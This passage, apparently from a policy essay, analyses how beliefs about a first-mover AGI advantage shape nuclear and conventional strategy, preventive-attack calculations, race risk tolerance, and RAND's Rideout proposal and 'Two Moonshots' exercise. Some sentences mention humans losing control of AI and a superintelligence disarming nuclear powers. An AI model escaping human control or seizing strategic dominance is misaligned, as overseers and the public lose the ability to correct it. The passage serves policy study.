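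Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger. Their reply is about humans losing control of AI. It also applies to unknown weapons, but it doesn't show that such weapons are likely. They also compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is right, it should make both believers and sceptics less confident.

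Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. He points to *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which Edward Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon propose a framework for this. They discuss limits set by physics and computational complexity, which Geist had already used to question disarming strikes. Fearon adds limits on information. No computer could predict next week's lottery numbers, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day a year from now, because it could not measure everything that affects the result.

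Fearon also lists limits on collective decisions, including Arrow's theorem, which he uses to support his doubts about how easily AI could reorganise an arms industry. The theorem, a result in economics, shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings of three or more options while meeting a few mild fairness conditions.

These limits matter most where a plan needs near-certainty, as a disarming strike on Russia does. They matter much less for conventional victory, which only requires a state to see and decide better than its opponent. If an enemy chooses between two roads at random, a general can't predict the choice, but he can cover both roads if he has enough troops. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out industrial mobilization either, since the United States converted its car factories to make tanks and aircraft in 1942.

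### What the choice of claim changes

A government that expects a rival to reach AGI first has to decide how much it would lose by waiting, and its answer depends on which of the four claims it believes.

| If the rival's lead would bring | What waiting puts at risk | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional victory | Allies and disputed territory | Dispersed forces, larger stocks of weapons, faster adoption of AI |
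| A disarming strike | Protection against nuclear attack and invasion | More survivable nuclear forces and command systems |
| Coercion without war | Whatever the rival demands | Secure means of retaliation, and less dependence on what the rival can cut off |
| Permanent dominance | Independence, for good | All of the above, and possibly drastic action if these would fail |

Preventive attack is the clearest case. Suppose a leader believes that bombing a rival's data centres would reduce the rival's chance of permanent dominance from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. The attack would make sense only if permanent dominance were more than five times as bad as nuclear war (0.10 / 0.02). If the leader instead put the rival's chance at 80 per cent and thought bombing would halve it, the attack would make sense if dominance were more than a quarter as bad as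 nuclear war (0.10 / 0.40). Neither estimate would justify the same risk merely to prevent a defeat like Iraq's in 1991.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons why such an attack may never happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is.

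The choice of claim also affects how much risk a government might accept in a race to build AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government that otherwise expected to lose its independence permanently might tolerate a 10 per cent risk to everyone, but it would be absurd to take that risk to win a conventional war.

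Experts also disagree about whether a fast race would be more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities, so getting through it quickly might help. Miles Brundage replies that fast racing is itself the problem, because competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is more persuasive if the first AGI brings a modest advantage that everyone can soon measure. If the first AGI would let the leader disarm the other states, they could find out too late.

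*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States should prepare to cope with whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as these change. The aim is to deter conflict and keep as many options open as possible.

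The proposal makes sense if a rival's lead would mainly threaten conventional forces, or would take years to become a disarming strike. The United States would then have time to respond, and much of the preparation would be useful even if AGI never came. The proposal would be a poor choice if a lead of a few months could become permanent. Hardening networks and protecting the nuclear deterrent would still be worthwhile in that case, because they would make the rival's task harder.

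RAND has also tested how people with different beliefs react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for direct government support.

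Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI even if it made relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

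The exercises do not prove that the belief caused the recommendations, because nobody assigned beliefs to participants at random. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. Participants were also giving advice in a game, where a mistake could not start a war.

Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. The president could not have learned from a yes alone whether Taiwan or the American nuclear deterrent was in danger, and those dangers call for different responses.
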